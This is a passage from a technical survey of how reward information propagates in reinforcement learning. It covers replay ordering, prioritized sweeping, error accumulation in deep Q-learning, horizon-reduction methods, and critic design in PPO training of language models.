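| 5 | D | 0.81 | 0 | empty |

All four values are now exact. The fifth backup changed nothing, but the learner had to perform it to detect that. With a threshold of 0.3, the learner would have stopped after three backups and left C at zero. The threshold also limits how far value propagates. In a long corridor with γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1, a threshold of 0.01 stops propagation at cell 459, however much compute remains.

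Kaelbling, Littman and Moore compared Q-learning, Dyna and prioritized sweeping on a grid of 3,277 states with a single goal. Q-learning used a step size of 1, while Dyna and prioritized sweeping could make up to 200 backups per real step. Like prioritized sweeping, Dyna learns a model, but it backs up state-action pairs at random.

| Needed to converge | Q-learning | Dyna | Prioritized sweeping |
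|---|---|---|---|
| Real steps | 531,000 | 62,000 | 28,000 |
| Backups | 531,000 | 3,055,000 | 1,010,000 |

Dyna is the relevant comparison for the order of updates, since it and prioritized sweeping both use a model. Prioritized sweeping needed a third as many backups as Dyna and less than half the experience. This 3 to 1 ratio of backups is far below the corridor's 100 to 1, probably because the agent was still exploring and each discovery set off a new round of backups. Prioritized sweeping saved experience but not computation compared with Q-learning, making nearly twice as many backups in about a nineteenth of the steps.

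A full backup can be expensive when an action has many possible outcomes, because it has to add up all of them. Van Seijen and Sutton (2013), in *Planning by Prioritized Sweeping with Small Backups*, replaced it with a correction for one successor at a time:

V(s) ← V(s) + γ p(s′|s) [ V(s′) − U(s,s′) ]

Here U(s,s′) is the value of s′ that the learner used when it last computed V(s). In the example, A's value rises from 0 to 1, so the learner raises C's value by 0.9 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.225 without using C's other outcome. The correction has no sampling noise, so it needs no step size.

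Because these corrections take so little computation, their version of prioritized sweeping applies them to all predecessors immediately and uses the queue only to decide which state's best action to recompute next. A state's priority is the total change in its action values since its best action was last recomputed. Many small changes in a state's successors therefore add up, whereas in Moore and Atkeson's version each can fall below the threshold and never trigger a backup.

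Van Seijen and Sutton tested the method in a maze where each move could end in any of up to 15 squares. With one cycle per real step, it performed almost as well as running value iteration to convergence after every step, which took more than 400 times as much computation. Neither of the two older versions of prioritized sweeping came this close with one cycle.

### Replaying an episode backward

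An agent without a model can use its memory to find which state came before each one it visited. In the early 1990s Long-Ji Lin proposed storing experience and replaying it from the last step to the first. Van Seijen and Sutton point out that prioritized sweeping generalises this idea. Backward replay passes value only along the recorded path, while a model lets the learner pass it to every known predecessor.

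*Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update* (Lee, Choi and Chung, 2018) gives an example with four states in a row and a reward for reaching the fourth. The memory holds one episode of five moves, in which the agent goes from state 1 to 2 to 3, back to 2, then to 3 and 4. One backward pass of Q-learning with a step size of 1 makes the greedy path correct after five updates. Random replay has to draw the last move, then a move from 2 to 3, then the first move, which takes 5 + 2.5 + 5 = 12.5 updates on average. Lee and colleagues found that random replay needs more than 40 updates to be nearly certain of making the path correct.

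A frozen target network removes the advantage of updating backward, because each backward pass then corrects only one more cell, as a forward sweep would. Correcting the 100-cell corridor takes 100 copies of the online network into the target network and, with one pass per copy, 10,000 backups.

Rotinov (2019), in *Reverse Experience Replay*, responded by removing the target network. He built each minibatch from transitions spaced 300 steps apart in memory, and moved to earlier transitions with each new minibatch. The method was unstable with a neural network until he drew about half of each minibatch at random. On mountain car it was competitive with DQN and better than Double DQN, but he averaged only three runs. On the Atari game Breakout it did better than a Double DQN agent that copied its target network every 10,000 steps. The two agents differed in both replay order and the use of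 a target network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order.

Lee and colleagues' own method, episodic backward update, keeps the target network and passes values backward while computing the targets. It samples a whole episode and makes a temporary table of the target network's estimates for every state in it. Starting from the last step, it computes each target and writes it into the table before moving to the previous step. The value network then takes one gradient step towards all these targets. The reward passes back through the table at full strength, so the network can still take small steps.

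When the network represents neighbouring states similarly, however, an estimate that is too high at one step raises the next target, and the repeated maximum compounds the error. The method therefore mixes the fresh target with the frozen estimate, with weight β on the fresh target. In the corridor, if the network fits its targets closely between copies, the reward moves back about 1/(1−β) cells per copy, which is two cells at β = 0.5, ten at β = 0.9, and the whole episode at β = 1.

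Lee and colleagues tested backward update with β = 1 in mazes whose states were pairs of digit images, chosen so that neighbouring squares would look different. In the mazes with the most walls, after 100,000 steps, the median agent's path was 2.3 times the shortest possible length with backward update, 16.6 times with one-step DQN, and 3.1 times with a DQN whose targets used rewards from the whole episode. In the mazes with the fewest walls, the DQN with whole-episode targets did slightly better than backward update.

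On Atari, where successive frames are nearly identical, β = 1 produced greatly inflated values, and β = 0.5 worked better in most games. The table gives scores over 49 games, scaled so that random play is 0% and a human player is 100%.

| Agent | Game frames | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10 million | 134% | 40% |
| Backward update, β = 0.5 | 10 million | 254% | 52% |
| Backward update, adaptive β | 20 million | 348% | 93% |
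| DQN | 200 million | 241% | 94% |

The adaptive version trains eleven networks with different values of β and regularly copies the best one to the others. A few games with huge gains dominate the means, so the medians are a better guide. Ten million frames are 2.5 million agent steps. By then, DQN has copied its target network about 250 times, or 62 if the copying interval is measured in parameter updates. Both counts are below the 459 copies at which the discount factor becomes the tighter limit, so faster propagation should help most at this stage of training. In Breakout, the adaptive agent's β was near 1 early on and later fell to about 0.5.

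### What theory says about reverse order

Reverse replay has a second benefit, which remains when the target network is frozen. *Online Target Q-learning with Reverse Experience Replay* (Agarwal, Jain and colleagues, 2021) studies Q-learning in which each estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features. It assumes that an exact backup of any such estimate is also a weighted sum of those features. Ordinary Q-learning can diverge even under this assumption. The paper introduces Q-Rex, which updates in reverse order towards frozen targets, and proves that it finds the optimal policy with a bounded number of samples.

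The proof relies on how noise combines with later updates. Each sampled transition is noisy because the state it leads to is random. In forward order, the next update is to that state, so the noise is correlated with the update and the errors need not cancel. In reverse order, every later update is to a state the agent visited before the transition happened, so the noise still averages to zero given those states, and the bias disappears.

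In the tabular setting, the number of samples Q-Rex needs grows as the fourth power of the effective horizon, the same power that Li and colleagues proved for ordinary Q-learning. Q-RexDaRe, a variant that reuses old data, reduces this to the third power, the best possible, without the explicit variance reduction that earlier model-free methods needed.

These results provide little evidence about moving a reward back faster. According to *A Tighter Convergence Proof of Reverse Experience Replay* (2024), the earlier analysis required the step size times the length of the replayed sequence to be at most 1/3. This limits the step size to 0.0033 for a sequence of 100 transitions, and with a step size that small, reversing the order speeds up propagation in the corridor by only 0.3%. The 2024 paper relaxes that condition and shows that larger steps and longer sequences can improve convergence.

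### Replaying the largest errors

Prioritized experience replay chooses individual transitions by their TD errors, with no model and no fixed order. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, draw transition i from memory with probability

P(i) = p_i^ω / Σ p_k^ω

where p_i is the size of the transition's last recorded TD error plus a small constant, and the sum covers the whole memory. Setting ω to 0 gives uniform sampling. Another version uses the transition's rank in the list of errors, which makes it less sensitive to outliers.

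The Blind Cliffwalk, a test problem in "Prioritized Experience Replay", has n states in a row and two actions in each. The wrong action ends the episode with no reward, and n right actions in a row earn a reward of 1. The memory contains every possible sequence of actions once. With n = 16, that makes 131,070 transitions, only one of which has a reward. Uniform replay draws that transition once in 131,070 updates on average. With the paper's step size of 1/4, the last state's estimate needs three such draws to pass half its true value. That takes about 393,000 updates on average, and the estimates for the other fifteen states can't improve much before then.

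An oracle that always chose the most useful transition needed orders of magnitude fewer updates, and the gap grew exponentially with n. Always choosing the transition with the largest recorded TD error also greatly reduced the number of updates. Much of this gain comes from finding one rare transition among many useless ones, a factor the corridor count does not include.

Always choosing the largest error fails if all estimates start at zero. In the corridor, every transition except the last then has a TD error of zero when the agent stores it. Updating cell 0 makes the true error at cell 1 nonzero, but the recorded priority of cell 1 does not change until the learner replays that cell. The learner keeps replaying cell 0 until the error there is too small for the computer to represent. Schaul and colleagues started from small random values and kept some chance of drawing every transition.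 They also describe adding each transition's error to the priority of the one before it, which imitates prioritized sweeping. *Prioritized Sequence Experience Replay* (2019) extends this to a longer run of preceding transitions.

Priorities also go out of date whenever the program copies new weights into the target network, because every target changes at once. Schaul and colleagues suggest a priority bonus for transitions that have not been replayed for a long time, with a larger bonus after each copy.

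On 49 Atari games, prioritized replay raised DQN's median score from 48% to 106% of the human level. On 57 games, it raised the median of the stronger Double DQN from 111% to 128%, and the agent matched its original performance in 38% to 47% of the training time. Later studies had mixed results. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (Panahi, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) tested several versions of prioritized replay on a chain of 50 states with a reward at one end, where faster propagation should matter most. All of them learned faster than uniform replay when evaluating a random policy with values stored in a table.

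With a neural network, the simplest version's error first rose sharply, probably because repeated updates on the rewarded transition also raised the estimates for nearby states. Copying the target network every 500 updates instead of every update reduced this spike but also slowed backward propagation, leaving little advantage over uniform replay. When the agent also had to learn a policy, none of the standard versions beat uniform replay on the chain, even with a table, or on four other control tasks. Recomputing every priority in memory every ten steps helped slightly with a table and not at all with a network, so out-of-date priorities don't explain the poor results.

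### When large errors are only noise

A large TD error may mean that value has just reached the next state, or only that the outcome was random. If a move gives +1 or −1 with equal probability, its TD error has a magnitude of about 1 even when its estimate is exactly right. In the corridor at α = 0.1 and γ = 1, the peak of the moving TD error has shrunk to 6% of the reward by the time it is 50 cells back. Sampling in proportion to the magnitude of the TD error would draw the random move about 17 times as often as the move at that peak.

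Uneven sampling also changes the values the learner settles on. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, so its true value is 0.1. Successes have larger errors, so the learner replays each one more often. With ω = 1 and no correction, the estimate settles where 0.1(1−v)² = 0.9v², which gives v = 0.25. For a penalty of 1 with probability 0.01, the learner would estimate the expected penalty at about nine times its true size. To correct this, Schaul and colleagues multiply each update by a weight that shrinks as the transition's sampling probability grows. They apply the full correction only at the end of training, arguing that a small bias matters less while targets are still changing.

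Panahi and colleagues replaced each recorded error with a learned estimate of its average, so that random positive and negative errors cancel. This method helped when the chain's final reward was noisy, but with neural networks it was generally no better than uniform replay. Noise is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that prioritized replay fails with networks. It may matter more in continuous control. According to *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026), small changes in an action or observation in these tasks can cause large swings in value, even for well-learned transitions.

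*Introspective Experience Replay* (Kumar and Nagaraj, 2022) combines prioritizing large errors with backward replay. The method finds the transitions with the largest TD errors and trains on a batch of consecutive transitions leading up to each one. It had the best score in 11 of 13 environments when compared with uniform, prioritized and hindsight replay (which relabels failed attempts with the goals they did reach). On a simulated walking robot, the combined method scored 4,349, compared with 3,597 for uniform replay, 1,578 for reverse order alone and 208 for largest errors alone.

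These scores average the best three of five runs, which can hide failures, and some of the winning margins are small. Each batch produces a single network update, so reward information cannot pass from one transition to the next during that update. The gain must therefore come mostly from the choice of transitions, since training on the steps before a surprise covers the path that led to it. Batches running forward from the surprise did worse in ten of the 13 environments.

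### Loops and branches

In a problem with loops, a single pass is not enough, whatever the order of updates. Suppose that leaving cell 0 succeeds half the time, with a reward of 1, and otherwise sends the agent back to cell 1. With γ = 0.9, the true value of cell 0 is 0.84, but the first backward pass gives 0.5 because cell 1's estimate is still zero. Each pass over the two cells reduces the error to 40.5% of its previous size, so five passes bring it down to about 1% of the true value. A priority queue keeps updating the two cells until the changes fall below its threshold.

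Branches without loops have an ideal update order, in which each state is updated after all the states it can lead to, but replaying a single stored episode may not follow that order. If one episode goes from X through Y to a small reward, and another goes from Z through Y to a large one, replaying the first and then the second leaves X with an outdated value. *Topological Experience Replay* (2022) joins the stored transitions into a graph and searches backward from the final states, so a change at Y reaches both X and Z. Building a minibatch takes time proportional only to its size. However, the method joins two episodes only where it can recognise that they visited the same state. Kumar and Nagaraj note that the method also mixes in prioritized replay to keep training stable.

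When branches never rejoin, backward replay can save even more than in the corridor. In the earlier tree with over half a million final states, TD(0) needed about ten million episodes to bring the start to half its value at α = 0.1. With a step size of 1, replaying the first episode backward gives the start its full value. If the final rewards were random, however, the start's estimate would equal the latest outcome. A step size of 0.1 would average the outcomes, but the same backward pass would then change the start by only 10⁻²⁰ of its value. In the tree, episodic backward update avoids this conflict between speed and averaging, because it passes the whole reward back through the targets and then moves each estimate 10% of the way to its target.

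## What neural networks change: generalisation and accumulated error

The counts so far assume a table, in which each update changes only one estimate. A neural network computes every estimate from the same weights, so correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others. This can carry a reward's value back much faster than a table allows. But the corrections are inexact, and bootstrapping passes each error on to earlier states.

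### One update changes many estimates

Write V(s) for the network's estimate and ∇V(s) for its gradient, the list of how much that estimate changes as each weight changes. An update at state s with TD error δ moves the weights by αδ∇V(s). The estimate for another state x then changes by approximately

αδ ∇V(x)·∇V(s)

In a table, the product of the two gradients is 1 when x and s are the same state and 0 otherwise. In a network, it is usually large for states that look alike.

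In the twenty-cell corridor with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, if the product is 0.9^d for cells d steps apart, no estimate changes in the first episode until the agent leaves cell 0. That one update raises cell 0 to 0.5, cell 1 to 0.45 and cell 19 to 0.07, so every estimate is half its true value. The reach is 19 after one episode, compared with 0 for the table. The second episode brings every estimate to three quarters of its true value.

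This works so well only because similarity between cells falls at the same rate as the discount. If the product were 0.99^d, the first episode would raise the starting cell to 0.41, about three times its true value. Value can also spread to states that have no connection to the reward. Suppose the original corridor has a side room that looks much like cell 0, with a product of 0.9, but has no path to the reward. The room's true value is 0, but its estimate rises to 0.45 after one episode and approaches 0.9 as training continues. Only training on transitions from that room corrects the estimate.

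A frozen target network removes some of this spillover. In the first period, the targets for cells 1 to 19 are all zero, so a network that fits its targets exactly returns those estimates to zero. For states in the training data, value then again moves back at most one cell per copy. It can move faster only where the fit is incomplete or the data have gaps.

Spillover probably contributed to two problems with replay described earlier: the early spike in error on Panahi and colleagues' chain, and the inflated Atari values under Lee and colleagues' full-strength backward updates.

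### How an error grows with distance

Suppose that every time the network fits a target, its estimate comes out too high by e. Cell 0 is then too high by e. Cell 1 inherits γe from cell 0 and adds its own e, and so on back along the corridor. The error at cell k is

e(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^k) = e(1 − γ^(k+1))/(1−γ)

which approaches e/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, an error of 1% of the reward per backup grows as follows.

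| Cell | True value | Accumulated error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 69 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 459 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

From cell 69 back, the accumulated error is larger than the value of the reward. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, most would cancel, and their typical total would level off at e/√(1−γ²), or about 0.07. The larger total requires errors with the same sign, which taking the maximum of noisy estimates produces. Shared weights can also give neighbouring states similar errors.

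Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the limit on accumulated error from 100e to 1,000e. In the blog post *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, Seohong Park suggests that this accumulation is the main reason designers almost never set γ above 0.999. If he is right, accumulated error also shortens the horizon indirectly, by discouraging designers from choosing a higher γ.

A constant error of e obscures a distant reward but doesn't reduce its contribution to the estimate, so the reach stays the same. A proportional error does shorten the reach. If the network passes back only 99% of each target, cell k's estimate can never exceed 0.99^(k+1) of its true value, so the reach stops at 67 however long training continues.

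### Too few backups or too much error

A trained value function may therefore fail to reflect a distant reward because training stopped before the value had propagated back far enough, or because accumulated errors swamped it. More compute allows more backups, which fixes the first problem but may not reduce the error that each backup adds.

| Test | If backups are too few | If each backup adds too much error |
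|---|---|---|
| Train for longer | Reach keeps growing | Errors level off or grow |
| Update the target network faster | Reach grows faster | Little gain, or instability |
| Fit each target more closely | Little change | Errors shrink |
| Use n-step targets | Estimates improve | Estimates improve |
| Look for impossible values | None, if training began with possible ones | Some may appear |

Comparing one-step with n-step targets, as many studies do, cannot separate the two explanations, because an n-step target reduces both the number of backups needed and the number of times an error enters. For the constant error above, it lowers the limit from e/(1−γ) to e/(1−γ^n), or from 100e to about 2e at γ = 0.99 and n = 64. Training for longer, updating the target faster and checking for impossible values are more informative tests.

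### Four robotics tasks and up to a billion transitions

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data and compute would be enough for long tasks. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from recorded behaviour. The agent had to learn to reach any goal from any starting state in as few steps as possible.

The researchers used four simulated tasks. In one, a robot arm moves eight cubes into position. In two others, it presses buttons to solve the puzzle Lights Out, with 20 buttons in one task and 24 in the other. In the last, a humanoid robot walks through a giant maze. Scripted controllers produced datasets of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions for each task. To isolate the problem of long-range decisions, the researchers gave the agent exact states instead of images and made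 sure the data covered what it needed to know.

None of the four standard methods tested solved all four tasks, even with a billion transitions. One of these, SAC+BC, learns values from one-step targets and keeps its policy close to the recorded actions. The researchers also ran it with 25-step targets on the puzzles and 50-step targets on the other tasks. The table gives success rates with 100 million transitions, after 1 million gradient steps and near the end of training at 5 million.

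| Task | One-step, 1M steps | One-step, 5M steps | n-step, 1M steps | n-step, 5M steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 20-button puzzle | 19% | 19% | 19% | 71% |
| 24-button puzzle | 13% | 14% | 3% | 21% |
| Humanoid maze | 7% | 36% | 82% | 91% |

With a billion transitions, the one-step method still scored 16% on each puzzle, while the n-step version scored 71% and 36%. On the 20-button puzzle, all the one-step method's successes came from one of the five test goals, whatever the size of the dataset.

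The cube task provides little evidence about value learning. Even n-step targets scored 0% there, while a two-level policy that only imitated the data, with no value function, scored 26%. The difficulty was probably in representing a long sequence of actions with a single policy. SHARSA, the researchers' own method, combines n-step values with a two-level policy. It scored 36% on the cubes and 96% on the 20-button puzzle with the same 100 million transitions.

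Park and colleagues also looked for a remedy that kept one-step targets. Enlarging the network about 35 times, to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but not enough to master them, and sometimes made performance worse. They also tried Transformers, ten value networks instead of two, a more expressive policy, weight decay, lower learning rates and larger batches. None of these changes substantially improved performance across all tasks.

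Two of their tests are directly relevant to the number of backups. Changing the target network's update rate made no substantial difference, but they tried only rates slower than the default of 0.005. A slower rate moves value back more slowly, so this test could not show whether the agent had too few backups. A better test was increasing training from 5 million to 25 million gradient steps, which improved results in the maze but made no significant difference on the other three tasks.

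A shortage of backups therefore seems to have been part of the problem in the maze, where the one-step method was also still improving between 1 million and 5 million steps. On the puzzles, its scores had stopped improving while the n-step version kept getting better on the same data, which is more consistent with accumulated error.

The maze also gives indirect evidence of how much a network generalises. Each gradient step used 1,024 transitions, so 5 million steps drew each of the 100 million transitions about 51 times. In a table with a separate entry for each transition, value could have moved back only about 51 steps, but goals in the maze can be thousands of steps away. The one-step method still succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 6% for simple imitation, so the network must have spread value between similar states.

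When Park and colleagues shortened the tasks by reducing the cubes to two and the buttons to 16, larger datasets generally helped the standard methods considerably. Those tests also used γ = 0.99 instead of 0.999, which made the effective horizon ten times shorter. The results on the harder tasks therefore don't mean that one-step learning fails to benefit from scale in general.

### The combination lock

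The same researchers built a simpler test, a combination lock, to measure value errors directly. It has H states in a fixed random order, with H between 256 and 4,096. In each state, one action leads to the next state and the other sends the agent back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, and γ is 1. The network receives each state as a binary code. Neighbouring states need not have similar codes, so generalisation gives little reliable help.

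In one experiment, DQN was trained with one-step and 64-step targets for 5 million gradient steps, each on a dataset with uniform coverage. As H grew, the one-step agent's performance fell faster. The two agents had similar TD errors, but the one-step agent's value errors were much larger and grew with distance from the goal. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates brought little or no improvement.

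Accumulated error would produce this pattern. With γ = 1, a constant error e per backup adds up in proportion to distance from the goal, without limit. In the longest lock, the start is 4,095 steps from the goal, so the error there could reach 4,095e with one-step targets but only 64e with 64-step targets. Small errors also matter most near the start. The wrong action in the first state adds only one step to a path of more than 4,000, so a slight error in the values can make it look better than the right one.

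But a shortage of backups could produce a similar pattern. If all estimates start at zero, then after m exact sweeps every state more than m steps from the goal has an estimate of −m, so the error in these states grows with distance from the goal. The similar TD errors don't rule this out, because TD errors can be small in states that no information about the goal has reached, as in the corridor.

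The amount of training makes a shortage of time less likely. At 512 transitions per gradient step, the agent drew each of the 8,192 state-action pairs in the longest lock about 312,500 times. Value had to cross 4,095 states in 5 million updates, which allows about 1,220 updates per state. The target network adds an average delay of 200 updates per state, so there was enough time if the network adjusted to a change in its targets within about 1,000 updates. A run with faster target updates, or one several times longer, would test this directly.

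Park and colleagues accept that a much larger network with a very low learning rate might eventually learn the lock from one-step targets, but they conclude that the compute and tuning required grow too quickly with the horizon to be practical.

### Values that exact backups could not produce

Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, found clearer evidence of error. They trained agents on the humanoid maze with rewards of −1 or 0, so no true value can be above zero. In 14 of 15 one-step runs, the average estimate rose above zero and grew to more than 900. Exact backups from initial values near zero could not produce such estimates, no matter how many the agent made. The one-step agents solved none of the maze's five tasks. The earlier maze agent with a 36% success rate used a loss function that kept its estimates between 0 and 1, which may be one reason it did better.

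Their remedy adds a constraint on estimates many steps apart. Suppose the data record an agent taking action a_i in state s_i and arriving in state s_j some steps later. Acting as well as possible after a_i cannot be worse, on average, than repeating the recorded actions as far as s_j and acting as well as possible from there:

Q*(s_i,a_i) ≥ E[ r_i + γr_(i+1) + … + γ^(j−i) max Q*(s_j,a) ]

If the estimate at s_i is below the right-hand side, a penalty pushes it up. A second penalty pushes a later estimate down when it implies that the recorded actions would earn more than the best possible behaviour from an earlier state. In the corridor, a recorded segment of twenty steps would let the exit reward raise every cell's estimate in one update. The ordinary one-step update remains, and the penalties slow training by about 5%.

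With segments of 64 steps, this method succeeded in 75.7% of maze attempts. Ordinary n-step targets did best at n = 4, with 38.4%, and fell to 6.1% at n = 64. Abraham and colleagues attribute the fall to poor recorded actions, which n-step targets treat as actions the agent would repeat. But 50-step targets gave 91% in the earlier maze study. The two studies differ in several ways, including their loss functions, so a target length that works well in one setup may not suit another.

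Longer segments improved the final success rate in all three settings where the researchers varied their length. Adding more transitions to each one-step batch either made no difference or made results worse. Extra compute therefore helped when it connected distant states, but not when it only added more one-step corrections. Chance outcomes are a weakness of the method, because the inequality holds on average while each penalty uses a single recorded path. When the researchers added random noise to the actions, the method still matched or beat one-step learning at every noise level tested.

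### Joining short routes into long ones

Park points out in *Q-learning is not yet scalable* that n-step targets reduce the number of backups only by a constant factor. Divide-and-conquer methods reduce it much further in tasks where the agent only has to reach a goal. If a goal is d steps away and the reward for reaching it is 1, its value is γ^d. For any intermediate state w, the best route from s to g is at least as short as the best route through w, so

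V*(s,g) ≥ V*(s,w) × V*(w,g)

*Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) turns this inequality into an update that joins two shorter routes. Each round can double the distance that the estimates cover, so 12 rounds could cover 4,096 steps. Taking the maximum over every possible w would favour states with overestimated values, so the method considers only states on the same recorded path and uses a softer form of the maximum.

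| Success with 1 billion transitions | One-step | Monte Carlo | Transitive RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid maze | 3% | 79% | 79% |
| 20-button puzzle | 19% | 47% | 97% |
| 24-button puzzle | 13% | 37% | 51% |

Monte Carlo targets did equally well in the maze, and n-step targets matched Transitive RL on each task once the researchers had found the best n. The one-step score for the maze may also understate what longer training can achieve. Several standard methods have the same scores as in the earlier study after 1 million gradient steps, and one-step learning in the maze improved considerably after that point.

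The doubling reduces the number of rounds but does not necessarily reduce the error by a similar amount. Suppose every join makes the estimated distance too short by the same amount, e. A route of H steps needs H−1 joins, whatever their order, so the total error is (H−1)e, the same as with one-step backups. Any gain in accuracy must come from smaller errors in each join or from errors that cancel.

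Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, try to make each join more accurate. Their method repeatedly halves a recorded path, down to single steps, and then trains on the shortest pieces first, so each longer estimate uses shorter ones that the network has already been trained on. It also takes no maximum over possible midpoints, which removes one source of overestimation. They report that error grows much more slowly with distance than under the usual backups. Because these joins only provide the lengths of recorded routes, a separate n-step objective combines parts of different recordings into shorter routes. On the five hardest long tasks in their benchmark, the average success rate was 64%, compared with 55% for the best earlier method.

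Divide-and-conquer can fail when actions have random outcomes. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teleporter that sends the agent either to a state one step from the goal or to a corridor ten steps long, with equal probability. At γ = 0.99 the true value is 0.938, but joining recorded steps gives 0.980, as if the agent could choose the lucky outcome every time. More data does not remove this error. The method also never updates the value of a goal that no recorded path connects to the current state.

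Chowdhury and colleagues address this by adding a one-step temporal-difference target, which averages over the possible outcomes of an action and needs no intermediate state. The joins still carry value over long distances. Across 19 tasks, some with random outcomes and some that required combining separate recordings, this mixture had the highest average success rate of the methods they compared.

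## Critics over long token sequences in language-model training

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers often train these models on mathematics and programming problems with reinforcement learning, rewarding a response only if its final answer is correct. A response can run to thousands of tokens, about as many steps as the longest routes through the humanoid robot's maze. The usual critic, a value function trained alongside the policy to evaluate its actions, learned largely from its own estimates about twenty tokens ahead, which worked badly on long responses. Most later methods avoid step-by-step propagation, but their critics still estimate values poorly in the middle of a response.

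### Text generation as a decision process

Each token is one step. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text with the token added. The episode ends when the model writes an end-of-response token. A program called a verifier then checks the answer and gives a reward, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Every earlier reward is 0.

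Designers usually set γ to 1, so the true value of a partial response is the probability that the current policy will finish it correctly. The effective horizon is then infinite, and a reward 8,000 tokens away should count in full. If the critic's estimates don't reflect that reward, the cause is training, not the discount.

As in the earlier branching example, the states form a tree whose branches never rejoin, because two different texts stay different whatever the model adds to them. Long partial responses almost never recur, so a tabular critic would learn nothing useful about them. Every critic for text therefore depends on a neural network that gives similar estimates to similar passages.

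### The direct share of a final reward

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, has been the standard way to train a language model with a critic. The model generates a batch of responses, and PPO estimates an advantage for each token, which is how much better that token was than the policy's average choice at that point. PPO then makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely, and it limits how far one update can change each probability.

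The advantages come from generalized advantage estimation (GAE). With γ = 1, it adds up the TD errors from the current token onward:

Â_t = δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …

where δ_t = r_t + V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t). The parameter λ works as it does for eligibility traces. At λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus the current estimate, R − V(s_t).

In ordinary PPO, the critic's target is this advantage plus its current estimate. Number the tokens backward, so that token 0 is the last one and V_k is the estimate just before token k. The target for V_k is then

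(1−λ)[ V_(k−1) + λV_(k−2) + … + λ^(k−1)V_0 ] + λ^k R

At k tokens before the final reward, the critic's training target includes that reward directly with weight λ^k, and the critic's own later estimates make up the rest. With the common setting of λ = 0.95, the reward's direct weight is 0.6% at 100 tokens and 5 × 10⁻²³ at 1,000.

The reward can still travel back through the estimates. As with eligibility traces, it moves in random jumps that average 1/(1−λ) steps, so each complete refit of the critic carries value back about 20 tokens at λ = 0.95. If all estimates start at zero and the critic fits every target exactly, its estimate for token k after n refits has reached a share of its true value equal to

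P(at most n−1 heads in k tosses), with a chance of heads of 1−λ

| Tokens before the last | Direct share, λ = 0.95 | Refits to half value, λ = 0.95 | Refits to half value, λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 6 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 51 | 11 |
| 8,000 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ | 401 | 81 |

With 8,000 tokens and λ = 0.95, the critic's estimate at the first token reaches about 2% of its true value after 360 refits and 98% after about 440. PPO computes all the targets for a batch from one version of the critic, so each batch allows at most one refit, just as each copy of a target network allows at most one backup. If training on a batch closes only a tenth of the gap to the targets, propagating the value across 8,000 tokens takes about 4,000 batches.

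These figures assume a critic that doesn't generalise, and a neural network can propagate value backward faster. But with γ = 1, discounting doesn't reduce the influence of the critic's initial estimates. They supply the part of each target that doesn't yet come from the reward, so a bad initial critic distorts the targets for a long time.

### Two faults in PPO's critic

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, studied why PPO failed on problems that need long written reasoning. In their runs, the model's responses became much shorter soon after training began, and its accuracy fell. They blamed two faults in the critic.

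One problem was how the critic was initialised. Developers commonly start it from a reward model, a network trained to score complete responses. Such a network tends to give unfinished text low scores, so its estimates rise as a response goes on even if the chance of success hasn't changed. Each rise produces a positive TD error. For instance, a steady rise of 0.001 per token adds about 0.02 to the advantage of every token except the last few dozen. The measured bias was strongest for the earliest tokens, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that it led the model to favour early tokens and end its responses sooner.

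The other fault was that the reward signal decayed at λ = 0.95. That setting came from video games and simulated robots, where rewards accumulate over an episode and their total is noisy. In mathematics training, the total is a single bounded number. A reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25 however long the response is, so bootstrapping has much less noise to remove.

Their method, VC-PPO, addresses each fault. Before the main training, it holds the policy fixed, generates responses, and trains the critic on their final rewards until its error is low. During the main training, it uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a smaller λ for the policy's advantages. With λ = 1, the critic learns from Monte Carlo targets, so every token in a response gets the final reward as its target in the first update. Value doesn't have to travel back step by step, and the count of 400 refits no longer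 applies.

Yuan and colleagues trained one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, with 32 billion parameters, and tested it on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, PPO scored 5.6% and VC-PPO scored 41.9%. VC-PPO scored 49.0% with a limit of 16,000 tokens, so the rise they report from 5.6% to 49.0% compares runs with different limits. The table compares runs at the shorter limit and includes GRPO, a method without a critic.

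| Method | λ for the critic | λ for the policy | AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no pretraining | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 1 | 29.4% |
| GRPO | no critic | no critic | 35.8% |

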